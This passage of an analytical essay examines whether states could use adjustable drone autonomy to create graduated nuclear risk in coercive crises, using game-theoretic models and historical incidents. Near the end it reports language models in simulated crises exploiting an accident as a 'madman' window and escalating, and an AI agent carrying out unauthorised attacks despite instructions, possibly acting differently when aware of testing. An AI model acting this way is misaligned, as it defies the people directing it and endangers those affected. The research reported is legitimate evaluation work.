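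Powell finds that no crisis occurs if both states know which is more resolute. The less resolute state knows that its opponent can always outlast it, so it quits before running any risk. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Each holds out a little longer and, when the other doesn't back down, learns that the other is tougher than expected, until one decides that the risk is too high.

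Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The highest bidder wins, but both sides run the risk set by the second-highest bid, because the danger stops growing when the lower bidder drops out. The comparison helps to explain why states run much less risk than their resolve would allow. In his example, each side thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 per cent, and a state whose own resolve is 10 per cent runs a risk of about 1.5 per cent. It would accept a 10 per cent risk for certain victory, but each increase in risk only somewhat improves its chance of winning. Powell chose these numbers to illustrate the model, but if the pattern holds, most of the bargaining takes place at risks of a few per cent or less, and an autonomy setting that can only produce larger risks is of little use.

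Adjustable autonomy would let states choose how fast the risk grows, but the models leave out this choice. In Powell's model, the risk grows along a fixed curve and states decide only when to stop. He notes that letting them change the rate would complicate the analysis enormously. Dixit and colleagues also fix the daily risks in advance and leave states' control over them to future work.

In a result that Powell cites, the economist Barry Nalebuff showed that the total risk states run doesn't depend on how steeply the danger rises, because they drop out sooner when a crisis becomes dangerous faster. Doubling the rate in the running example from 1 to 2 per cent a day would then move the usable range from roughly days 5–8 to roughly days 2.5–4 and change nothing else. On this view, a looser setting shortens the contest without helping the state that loosened it, since both states face the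 same danger.

The result is a serious objection to the idea, but it assumes that governments can quit at any moment. Real governments must meet, argue, consult allies and send orders. At 8 per cent a day, the total risk would enter the range after about 15 hours and leave it after about 25, so a coercing state could easily pass through the range before the target government had agreed on a reply. A slower rate at least gives the target time to comply, and control over the pace may be the more useful benefit of a finely adjustable setting.

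Dixit and colleagues model such a contest numerically over the thirteen days of the Cuban crisis. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and catastrophe is worth between 0 and −10 to each side, which alone knows its own value. One government in ten would therefore never concede. The daily chance of disaster starts at 1 per cent, reaches Kennedy's own estimates of 20 per cent or more in the middle of the crisis, rises sharply on 26 and 27 October, and reaches 100 per cent on the 28th, when American invasion plans would have gone ahead. The cumulative chance of disaster is about 60 per cent. They stress that their inputs are guesses, and the total is high largely because the daily risks they chose are high.

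Their results for the chance of concession may be more useful. That chance falls sharply in the last two days, because by then only the toughest governments are still in the contest. In the strait example, a fall from 60 to 40 per cent would lower the upper limit from 7.9 to 3.5 per cent. The coercing state should then stop pressing, even though the danger it has created is at its greatest and its leaders may see that danger as their strongest leverage.

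### When a looser setting also makes the force stronger

Military strength plays almost no part in the simple brinkmanship models, but changing a force's autonomy can affect its strength as well as the shared risk. A drone that keeps hunting for targets after its radio link fails is more dangerous to everyone, and it is also a better weapon against an enemy who jams its communications.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds a trade-off to the model, in which bringing more force to bear improves a state's odds in a conventional fight but also raises the risk of nuclear escalation. According to Schram's appendix to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), the challenger chooses how much power to use, and therefore its chance of winning, while the defender chooses how steeply the nuclear risk rises with that power. The challenger brings less power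 when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. A sharper trade-off makes conflict at high levels of violence less likely and conflict at lower levels more likely.

Schram objects that the model lets the defender change the nuclear risk publicly and believably without affecting who would win the conventional fight, as if it were announcing a new alert level. Adjustable autonomy would fit the model badly for the same reason, and also because a single state would be choosing both power and risk with one control.

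In the running example, suppose the two states fight over the strait. A setting that gives the coercing state a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of disaster has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 19, or about 0.3. A looser setting with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 2 per cent chance of disaster has an expected payoff of about 0.2. With these payoffs, each extra percentage point of disaster risk must come with a rise of nearly 20 points in the chance of winning to leave the state no worse off, and few software changes are likely to achieve that.

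A stronger force can also help before any fighting starts. If the target expects a 50 per cent chance of losing the strait even if it stands firm, holding out is worth 0.5 to it instead of 1. The lower limit then falls from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent while the upper limit stays at 7.9 per cent, so the range nearly doubles in width. The coercing state would need less shared risk because its ordinary military power would put more of the pressure on the target. In Schram's model, a stronger force may also end the fight sooner and so lower the total risk.

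*Threading the Needle* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, takes a similar view of coercion between nuclear powers. It argues that a threat succeeds when the challenger has a "Goldilocks option", an operation strong enough to inflict a limited defeat but restrained enough not to start an escalatory spiral. The challenger also needs nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so that the target would rather concede than escalate. The operation must stay within limits on geography, targets, the size and type of forces, and time, because more can go wrong in a longer operation.

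These limits are nearly the same as those that make up an autonomy setting, but the challenger in *Threading the Needle* tightens them to keep the risk tolerable and relies on the prospect of defeat to move the target. The article predicts that good opportunities will be rare because the restraints that hold down the risk also make military success harder. Autonomy could ease that difficulty if it made a force more effective within tight limits on area and targets. A government with such a force would have little reason to loosen those limits just to frighten the target.

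### The kinds of crisis where graduated risk matters

States can use this kind of risk in only some crises between nuclear powers. One typology sorts crises by whether either side has strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation. Leaders have more control when command institutions are reliable, both sides understand each other's red lines, conventional fighting stays away from nuclear forces, and the governments can talk to each other.

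| Type of crisis | Reasons to use nuclear weapons first | Leaders' control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Low | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

Graduated risk belongs mainly in a brinkmanship crisis, the kind that Schelling had in mind.

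In a stability-instability crisis, the chance of nuclear war is so low that the conventional balance tends to decide the outcome. Suppose only one drone incident in 10,000 would lead to nuclear use. Ten times as many incidents would still leave the total risk of nuclear use far too small to influence either side, although the incidents themselves might matter. A coercing state could try to turn such a crisis into a brinkmanship crisis by giving up some control, for instance by letting its drones operate near the other side's missile bases or submarines. That would be a much larger change than one more step in a graduated threat.

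A staircase crisis has the opposite problem. Leaders are in control, but one of them may choose to use nuclear weapons if the other crosses a particular line. During the Kargil War, India accepted heavier casualties by keeping its forces on its own side of the Line of Control in Kashmir, because crossing it might have provoked Pakistan to use nuclear weapons. Where the danger is small on one side of a line and very large on the other, there is no gradual slope of the kind Schelling relied on, and a machine that strays across could take the risk from below the lower limit to above the upper one in a single incident.

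In a firestorm crisis, the risk may exceed what the coercing state can accept even before that state changes the drones' autonomy. Signals are also hard to send when either side may fear an immediate attack. Tightening the drones' rules would be more sensible than loosening them.

Real crises fall between these types and can change over time. A government that gives its forces more autonomy to gain leverage also reduces its own control, which could push a staircase crisis towards a firestorm. A target state with a small or vulnerable arsenal might treat even a modest increase in autonomy as preparation for a first strike.

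### How precise the setting has to be

With the original payoffs, the top of the usable range is about 1.6 times the bottom. A state aiming for the middle, at around 6.3 per cent, could set the risk about a quarter too high or a fifth too low and still be within the range. This tolerance grows quickly as the target becomes more likely to yield. If the chance of yielding is 80 per cent, the top is more than four times the bottom, and a fairly crude setting would be enough. If it is 50 per cent, the range runs only from 5 to 5.3 per cent, and no real force could be set that precisely.

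The size of the steps also matters. If each step multiplies the risk by less than about 1.6, the control can't skip over the original range. Some changes of setting are far larger. In the earlier hypothetical, removing the human operators raised the rate of wrongful shots tenfold, from 0.002 to 0.02 a day. If one wrongful shot in ten leads to disaster, the total risk over 30 days is about 0.6 per cent with operators, which is useless as a threat, and about 5.8 per cent without them, which happens to fall in the range. But the same change produces a risk of about 18 per cent if one shot in three leads to disaster, and about 2 per cent if one in thirty does. Smaller steps would be safer. If each raised the risk by half, the coercing state would need six to get from 0.6 per cent to about 6.8 per cent, and it could stop at any of them if the target gave way.

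A state with only coarse settings can partly compensate by changing how long the force stays out, since the total risk depends on the daily rate multiplied by the number of days. A force that creates a 2 per cent risk a day can stay out for three days instead of six. This works only if the state knows the rate and can bring the force back on time. Estimates from the Cuban missile crisis suggest that the rate is hard to know. On the day the quarantine took effect, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the crisis working groups, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

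## Whether each step changes the risk by a known amount

Kennedy and Ellsberg each gave a single figure for the chance of war. That figure combines two quantities that a government would have to learn about in different ways. The engagement rate is how often a force fires when no leader wanted it to. The escalation chance is the probability that one such engagement leads to war. If a drone patrol has a 5 per cent chance a day of an unintended engagement, and one engagement in five leads to war, the risk of war is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent a day.

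Changes to the autonomy setting affect different factors in that product. In the six-setting naval example, replacing human approval with a veto mainly raises the engagement rate. Arming the drones with anti-ship missiles mainly raises the escalation chance, because each mistake would kill more sailors. Letting the drones fire on crewed boats raises both.

The same 1 per cent daily risk of war can also describe very different crises. If there is a 20 per cent chance of an engagement each day, and a one-in-20 chance that it leads to war, the two navies would have an incident about every five days and some opportunity to learn how the other reacts. If the daily chance of an engagement is only 1 per cent but any engagement leads to war, they would probably go weeks without an incident, and the first one would start a war.

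Mistakes in the two estimates multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the daily risk could be anywhere from 0.25 to 4 per cent. The total risk could then take anywhere from just over one day to about 20 days to reach 5 per cent, the bottom of the usable range in the strait example.

### Errors that did not lead to war

Armed forces have killed the wrong people many times without starting a war. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

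Iran made a worse mistake on 8 January 2020, when one of its air-defence crews shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had just fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were expecting a counterattack. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted it, and the confrontation with the United States still eased.

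These cases show that an unintended engagement need not escalate, but they are poor evidence of how often one would escalate in a disputed strait. The Patriots hit aircraft from their own coalition during a war already under way. The airliner was Ukrainian and many of its passengers were Iranian or Canadian, so the United States had little reason to retaliate. A drone that sank one of the target state's patrol boats would kill sailors serving the government that had to decide how to respond.

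Pauly and McDermott mention some closer parallels. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. None of these led to war between the states involved. The Iranian case partly resembles the outcome a coercing state would want. About two weeks after the shooting, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq, and some historians think one reason was fear of open American intervention, which the shooting had strengthened. But Iran was exhausted after nearly eight years of fighting and had been losing ground, so it is hard to say how much the shooting contributed.

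The destruction of the USS *Maine* in Havana harbour in 1898 had the opposite result. Its cause is still disputed, and an accident is one of the main explanations. Two successive American administrations had tried to avoid a war with Spain, but Pauly and McDermott write that the loss of the ship so angered Congress that it chose one. This list is too short to show how often such incidents lead to war, especially as people tend to remember them because of what followed.

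### Where the chance of escalation comes from

Pauly and McDermott trace the risk in a nuclear crisis to three sources: accidents, leaders' limited control over themselves, and their limited control over others. Leaders can make accidents more likely by putting forces on higher alert, moving them closer to the enemy, or letting pilots fly dangerously near other aircraft, known as buzzing. Schelling called buzzing the purest real-life example he could think of. A looser autonomy setting would also raise the risk mainly through accidents.

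Pauly and McDermott would replace Schelling's smooth slope with a series of ledges, because leaders still have to choose what to do after an accident. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and can jump again or climb back up. The chance of escalation then depends on several decisions. If the target state retaliates after half of all wrongful engagements, and two in five retaliations grow into a war, one wrongful engagement in five leads to war.

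How much a step changes the risk depends heavily on the leaders' state of mind. Anger makes people accept more risk and expect to win, while fear makes them more cautious, so the sinking of a patrol boat could lead an angry cabinet to strike back and a frightened one to withdraw. Leaders also tend to think their adversary is more united and disciplined than it is, so they may mistake a malfunction for something the adversary ordered.

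Pauly and McDermott expect emotional reactions to change little until one event sets off a much larger shift. This makes it hard for a state using a graduated threat to judge the risk of each step. If its opponent has stayed calm through four incidents, the state might conclude that the chance of escalation is low, even though a fifth could provoke a much stronger reaction.

Leaders can also lose control of their own side. Indian commanders along the Line of Control in Kashmir have started skirmishes with Pakistani forces without approval from New Delhi. Greater autonomy could reduce this kind of risk. A drone doesn't act out of pride or revenge, so replacing an aggressive commander with software might prevent some unauthorised violence. But the force would be safer only if the software's mistakes were less dangerous than the commander's, and leaders can't tell that from the autonomy setting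 alone.

### Lost control in the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of successful brinkmanship, yet much of the danger came from events that Kennedy neither ordered nor foresaw. When an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which was standard procedure because American forces were on high alert. Early-warning radars that the Americans had hastily set up to face south were prone to false alarms, and there were several false warnings of missiles during the crisis.

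Kennedy accepted some risk when he chose the quarantine, but he hadn't chosen to put nuclear weapons on those fighters. An order to raise the alert level changed many things at once, through procedures that the people at the top did not have in mind. A drone force could have the same problem if loosening one limit also activated an old default rule elsewhere in the software.

In October 1969, Richard Nixon sent 18 nuclear-armed B-52 bombers towards Soviet airspace to frighten Moscow and Hanoi. Untrained crews loaded the bombers at one base, and two aircraft came so close to each other that a classified Air Force report later called the operation unsafe. Nixon probably had no idea that the flights also raised the chance of a collision between his own bombers.

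The loss of the other U-2 and its pilot over Cuba shows that an engagement need not lead to war. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured an air strike on any missile site that shot down an American plane, but he held back. The chance of escalation that afternoon depended heavily on his judgement, so no Soviet planner could have known it in advance.

These events put pressure on Khrushchev, so Cuba is reasonable evidence that shared risk can influence a government. It is much weaker evidence that a government can raise that risk by a known amount, since Kennedy's and Ellsberg's estimates of the risk differed by at least a factor of 20.

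### What testing can establish

A military can at least test its machines before a crisis. Suppose its drones go through 300 realistic encounters without a wrongful engagement. If the true error rate were 1 per cent per encounter, this would still happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test therefore rules out only error rates above about 1 per cent.

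The perfect test record is consistent with an error rate of 1 per cent and with one close to zero. At 1 per cent, a patrol that meets 20 ambiguous contacts a day has about an 18 per cent chance of a wrongful engagement each day. If one in five wrongful engagements leads to war, the risk of war is about 3.6 per cent a day, and the total would pass 7.9 per cent, the top of the usable range, in little more than two days. If the error rate is close to zero, the patrol would put hardly any pressure on anybody.

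A coercing state needs errors to be possible and needs to know how common they are, whereas an ordinary safety engineer only has to show that they are very rare. To estimate the rate to within about a quarter, roughly the tolerance in the strait example, the state would have to observe around 60 failures. If the chance of an engagement is 5 per cent a day and there are 20 contacts a day, about one contact in 400 ends in failure, so the state would need roughly 25,000 trials to measure a single setting.

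Simulations could supply that many trials cheaply, but they are useful only if they resemble the real encounters. The target state has good reasons to make the real ones different, by jamming the drones, sending decoys or changing how its boats approach. Drones that run the same software also share its flaws, so if all 40 would misread the same unusual radar return, a test that leaves out that return will miss the fault however many drones take part.

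While operators must still approve each shot, a military can also count how often they reject a wrongful one proposed by the software, and use that to estimate how often the software would fire wrongly without them. In the earlier example, where the software wrongly classed one contact in 1,000 as hostile, it would propose a wrongful shot about once every 50 days, so a two-week crisis would most likely produce none. The military would have to rely on years of peacetime records, collected when neither side was trying to frighten the other.

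None of this measures the escalation chance. If we treat the Korean and Iranian airliners, the Belgrade embassy and Flight 752 as fair samples of one underlying probability, the same calculation as before shows that four peaceful outcomes rule out only an escalation chance above about 53 per cent. A government could double its estimate of that chance from one in five to two in five, which would also double its estimate of the overall risk of war, without contradicting any of those cases.

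### When both sides loosen their settings

The effect of a step also depends on what the other side's forces are doing. Let *a* be the coercing state's autonomy level and *b* the target state's, and suppose, purely for illustration, that the daily risk of war in per cent is

0.2(a + b) + 0.2ab.

The shared risk combines the danger each force creates by itself with the danger that arises when the two forces meet, because one side's machines may react to the other's mistakes. The risk added by each step therefore depends on the other side's level of autonomy. Each step by the coercing state adds 0.4 percentage points when the target is at level 1 and 1.0 when it is at level 4.

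| Coercing state's level | Daily risk, target at level 1 | Daily risk, target at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.8% |

Even allied forces can react to each other in this way. In the same 2003 campaign, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar after it locked onto the aircraft. If the two forces were adversaries and software operated both, people might not have time to find out that the first lock was a mistake.

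A coercing state that had somehow measured in peacetime how much each of its steps raises the risk, against a target at level 1, would therefore be wrong by a factor of two and a half once the target had gone to level 4. It might not know that the target had moved. If the coercing state stays at level 2 throughout, the target's move alone raises the daily risk from 1.0 to 2.8 per cent, and the cumulative risk reaches 5 per cent in less than two days instead of about five. To get back to 1.0 per cent, the coercing state would have to lower its own level almost to zero, giving up its means of pressure while the target kept its own.

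Nobody has measured an interaction like this, and it could be smaller or even have the opposite effect. Crews who know that the other side's drones are quick to fire may keep their distance, which would reduce the number of encounters. The formula still illustrates why a step doesn't change the risk by a fixed amount. Two governments can each take a step they consider modest and together create a danger that neither would have chosen.

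### When a looser setting lowers the risk

A looser setting might not even raise the total risk once fighting has started. In Schram's model of a conventional war that may turn nuclear by accident, the hazard rate of a nuclear exchange is *n*, which is higher when forces are more prone to accidents or when nuclear launch decisions are more automated. The defender's chance of winning the conventional war is *p*. The war ends conventionally at the rate α/(p(1 − p)), where α is a constant that sets the pace. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is then

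n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when the two sides are evenly matched, so wars between such sides last longest. Schram reasons that evenly matched armies trade victories and defeats, and neither has a clear reason to stop. A lopsided war ends sooner and leaves less time for an accident. Most of the empirical studies he cites support the link between parity and long wars, though he notes that it does not always hold.

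Suppose α is 0.05 and a looser setting doubles the nuclear hazard rate but also makes the defender's force much stronger. The results below are for time measured in days.

| Nuclear hazard rate (n) | Defender's chance of winning (p) | Expected length of the war | Chance of a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 4.8 days | 4.8% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 4.5 days | 9.1% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 4.4 days | 8.8% |
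| 0.02 | 90% | 1.7 days | 3.5% |

Each day of the 90 per cent war is twice as dangerous, but the war is so much shorter that the total risk falls from 4.8 to 3.5 per cent. A coercing state that loosened its autonomy setting to frighten its opponent could therefore make a nuclear exchange less likely.

The reversal needs a very large change in military strength. With these figures, the defender's chance of winning has to rise from 50 to more than about 85 per cent before the total risk falls at all. A software change that raised the defender's chance of winning to 60 per cent would leave the chance of a nuclear exchange nearly twice as high as before. The model also starts when shooting starts, so it does not apply to drones that are still only patrolling. Schram leaves for later work the possibility that faster decisions themselves make escalation more likely, which is one of the main worries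 about autonomous forces. The usual assumption that more autonomy means more risk probably still holds for most single steps, but it is least secure where autonomy would make a force dominant.

Schram also finds that a higher nuclear risk can weaken deterrence, because it frightens both the defender and the challenger. With the payoffs in the strait example, and ignoring the losses from conventional fighting, a defender with even odds of winning should fight only if the chance of disaster is below about 2.6 per cent. A nuclear hazard rate of 0.004 gives a risk of 2.0 per cent, so the defender fights. Doubling the rate raises the risk to 3.8 per cent, and the defender does better to give way. A challenger who understood this would be more inclined to attack. A state that uses autonomy to deter could therefore take one step too many and become less willing to carry on.

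### Simulated crises between language models

There have been too few real crises to estimate frequencies, but researchers can have AI models play invented ones repeatedly. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously declared an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

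In the games, an action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended. Payne knew the accident rate exactly, as no real government would, but the consequences depended on how the players reacted.

About 86 per cent of the games had at least one accident. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 described its accident in its written reasoning as a "madman" window, because the opponent might now think GPT-5.2 would escalate unpredictably. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up, and no model chose any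 of the eight options that involved a concession.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. Payne's main text attributes the other two to accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the severe but more limited actions it had selected, although several footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. If the main text is right, accidents with a known and fairly low probability caused two of the three all-out wars, but only because the players had already escalated to a level where one more accident could start one.

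GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale with a top value of 1,000. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have badly underestimated how far it would go under a deadline, and coercive demands often come with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

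These percentages are not estimates of what real governments would do. The models played national leaders and did not control weapons. Payne acknowledges that 21 games is a small number, and newer versions have since replaced the models. Nearly every game also reached nuclear use, which no real crisis between nuclear powers has done. The more useful finding is that players facing the same accident rule behaved very differently from one another, and one behaved very differently across scenarios.

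Earlier work is now mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models of the time tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

Tests of AI agents in computer security have measured rates of unauthorised behaviour, and these also vary widely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in UK AI Security Institute simulations with the models' safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. The models may have behaved differently if they noticed that they were in a simulation. Such agents differ greatly from armed drones, but a military that replaced the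 model inside its drones could likewise change the engagement rate without changing the autonomy setting.

### Knowing only which setting is riskier

A supporter of adjustable autonomy can answer that nobody on Schelling's slope knows the exact odds either, so a coercing state might only need to know that setting 4 is riskier than setting 3. It could start at a very low risk, loosen one limit, wait for a response, and loosen another if none came.

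A government can be confident that some changes raise the risk without measuring by how much. Sending twice as many drones into the same waters under the same rules will almost certainly produce more encounters and more mistakes, and so will widening the list of permitted targets while leaving everything else alone. In the early steps, misjudging the size of an increase does little harm as long as the total risk stays far below what the government would accept. It is less clear that replacing human crews with software raises the risk, because crews also make mistakes.

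The coercing state cannot tell from a ranking when to stop, however, and it will learn very little about that during the crisis. If the true risk of war is 1 per cent a day, there is a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten days without one. If the risk is 3 per cent a day, the chance is still 74 per cent. Ten quiet days are therefore only weak evidence that the risk is the lower one, and a government that was reassured by them could loosen the setting again when it was already close to its limit.

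Unintended engagements would be somewhat more informative than wars, because they should be more common. The chance of ten days without an incident is about 60 per cent if the engagement rate is 5 per cent a day, but only about 20 per cent if it is 15 per cent a day. An attentive military could therefore notice fairly soon, perhaps after one or two incidents, that it had misjudged its drones' engagement rate by a factor of three. It would still not know the chance that an engagement would escalate, and each incident it learned from could also start the war.

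If the target is very likely to yield, the usable range is wide, and a ranked list of settings with a rough idea of how much each changes the risk might be enough to stay within it. If the chance of yielding is only 60 per cent, the range is much narrower, and a government could not establish from past incidents or any feasible programme of tests that a particular setting would fall within it.

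## Whether an adversary can see the setting

A coercing state puts no pressure on a target that doesn't notice the danger, even if the coercing state knows exactly how much danger each setting creates. In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. Moscow had loaded the torpedoes in secret, and the US Navy assumed that submarines of that class had none. The American crews hunting the submarines did not know they were risking nuclear war, so the risk gave Washington no reason to be more careful.

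### Why software is harder to see than hardware

Horowitz discusses two characteristics of autonomous weapons in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills" and in a talk, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. The weapons may act faster than people can, and they may leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. An adversary can't see either characteristic in a drone moored at a pier. The adversary can see the drone's speed only when it reacts to something, and even then may not be able to tell how much control people have over it.

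Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a state that automates its nuclear response to commit itself in advance may struggle to demonstrate this before a crisis or war, because the automation is in software. They compare the state to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that the first can no longer swerve.

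Satellites can photograph bombers when a government disperses them to other airfields. Fuelling an older liquid-fuelled missile takes trucks, crews and time. An adversary can believe such preparations because they take substantial resources and the government cannot hide them. Switching a drone from acting only with human approval to acting unless a human vetoes it may take one encrypted command, and the drone looks the same afterwards. An officer can also reverse the change within seconds, so an adversary that learned the setting could not rely on it being the same the next day.

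The target can easily see some parts of the setting, such as how many drones there are, where they patrol and often what weapons they carry. It has to infer who approves a shot, which targets the software may engage, what the software treats as hostile, and what it does when the link fails. These hidden limits are what autonomy adds to the threat. A coercing state that wants the target to notice will therefore be tempted to send more drones closer, which navies could do with crewed ships long before they had autonomous ones.

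### Signs that a target state could look for

Announcements are the easiest evidence for a government to produce. It may declare that its drones will fire without human approval in order to impress its own voters, and it loses almost nothing if the declaration is false. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) considers the extreme case of a state that claims to have built a system that would start a war and that no leader could stop. CNAS does not think such a claim would be credible. A promise that an autonomous ship will fire back if attacked is easier to believe, but it worries only an adversary that is considering an attack.

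A declared exclusion zone commits the state more, because it has to enforce the zone or lose face. But an adversary could also read the zone as a sign of a missile test, an exercise or a territorial claim. Leys imagines China declaring an air defence zone over disputed islands, and the United States flying patrols through it because it rejects the claim. A state can also easily declare a zone while keeping its force on a tight setting. The zone can even reduce the danger it is meant to signal, since drones make fewer mistakes when boats stay away.

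Control-link traffic is hard to interpret. Drones that plan their own movements need fewer messages from their operators, so light traffic might indicate a looser setting. But Leys notes that a military may also cut its drones off from wireless communication to protect them from hackers. Changing from approval to veto might hardly affect the traffic, because in both modes the drone sends its pictures to an operator. The difference may be one short message per engagement, either permission to fire or an order not to. A military could also transmit meaningless encrypted data to make an unsupervised patrol look supervised, or order a supervised one to limit its transmissions so that it looks unsupervised.

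The target can learn more by probing. It could send an uncrewed boat towards the patrol and time the response. If a drone fires half a second after the boat crosses some line, no operator considered that shot at the time. A slow response is much weaker evidence that an operator was involved, because a programmer can add a delay. A drone may also turn and aim its gun quickly by itself but still need approval to fire. To learn the firing rule, the target has to provoke a shot, which could start the clash it is trying to avoid. A coercing state that expects a probe can also raise the drones' autonomy briefly and lower it again afterwards.

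Withdrawing crews is easy to see and hard to fake, but it doesn't prove that a state has given its machines more autonomy. In another of Leys's scenarios, a report to Congress recommends replacing American soldiers on the Korean border with robotic sentries, to save money and reduce the risk to the soldiers. The South Korean government objects to losing the troops. Soldiers who might die there make it harder for an American president to stay out of a war, whereas a president would not have to avenge robots. A target state could likewise read a withdrawal as a sign of weaker resolve. The crews may also still be controlling the machines from a bunker a thousand kilometres away.

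A spy in the control room or an intercepted order would give the target the most direct evidence of the setting. A captured drone might also help. Horowitz and his co-authors mention the American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011 and left sensitive technology in Iranian hands. But a wreck could at best reveal the rules loaded on the day of the crash, and the other drones may have received new ones since. The coercing state can plant false orders, though they have to fit everything else the target can observe. A target that has learned the setting from a spy will keep quiet about it, so the coercing state may wrongly conclude that nobody has noticed and loosen the setting further.

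An incident is the most dramatic sign of the setting, but it can be hard to interpret. CNAS points out that if an autonomous system fires on another country's forces, that country may not know whether the shot was a deliberate signal or an accident. In a third scenario from Leys, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet and Russia blames the automatic targeting system, a claim nobody outside Russia can check. A government could fire on purpose and blame the software, or blame an operator for a mistake its software made.

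### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

A coercing state gains most if the target believes in a danger that doesn't exist. In the strait example, the prize is worth 1, a disaster costs 19 and the target has a 60 per cent chance of yielding. A threat that carries a 6 per cent risk is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.06 × 19, or about 0.14. If the target believes the risk is 6 per cent but it is really 0.6 per cent, the threat is worth about 0.55, nearly four times as much. A sensible target will work this out and discount any sign of danger that a state on a tight setting could easily produce.

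A government also has reasons to hide a loose setting. An adversary that knows the drones fire at 500 metres can keep its boats at 600. It will jam the drones if it knows they go home when they lose their link, but buy decoys if it knows they keep hunting. The government may also want to avoid an argument at home. Leys cites a 2013 survey in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 26 per cent supported them. Support rose in a later study that described the weapons as saving soldiers' lives and other countries as certain to build them.

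Sometimes a state doesn't care what the adversary believes. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, although a deterrent is of little use if the adversary doesn't know about it. Former Soviet officers say it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they trusted the system to retaliate after their deaths. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that governments view automation so differently that they may misjudge how much risk an adversary will run.

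Both motives can affect a single government. Its diplomats want the adversary to believe that the drones may fire at any moment, while its admirals want to keep the firing distance and the list of permitted targets secret. They could compromise by announcing that the setting is loose without explaining the rules. But the adversary would then find it harder to tell the claim from a bluff, and its captains wouldn't know which manoeuvres to avoid.

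### What the target state can infer

Suppose the target state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the setting is high. It then observes a fall in radio traffic that it considers twice as likely under a high setting as under a low one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the setting is high:

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.46.

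If a high setting means an 8 per cent risk of disaster and a low one means 1 per cent, a target that thinks there is a 46 per cent chance the setting is high perceives a risk of about 4.2 per cent (0.46 × 8 + 0.54 × 1). It would yield at 5 per cent, so it holds out, even though the real risk is 8 per cent. The evidence has raised the perceived risk by only about one percentage point, from 3.1 per cent.

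To perceive a 5 per cent risk, the target would have to be about 57 per cent sure that the setting was high. Two independent signs of the same strength would be enough, since together they would make the target about 63 per cent sure and raise the perceived risk to 5.4 per cent. But the signs may share a cause. A naval exercise could explain both a closed zone and a quiet radio, and a target that counted them as separate evidence would be too confident.

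The coercing state could try to make up for the target's doubt by creating more real danger. If the target remained 46 per cent sure, the high setting would have to carry a risk of about 9.7 per cent for the perceived risk to reach 5 per cent. In the strait example, the most the coercing state should accept is 7.9 per cent, so even the original 8 per cent was slightly too much. The target's uncertainty can therefore eliminate a usable range that exists when both sides know the odds.

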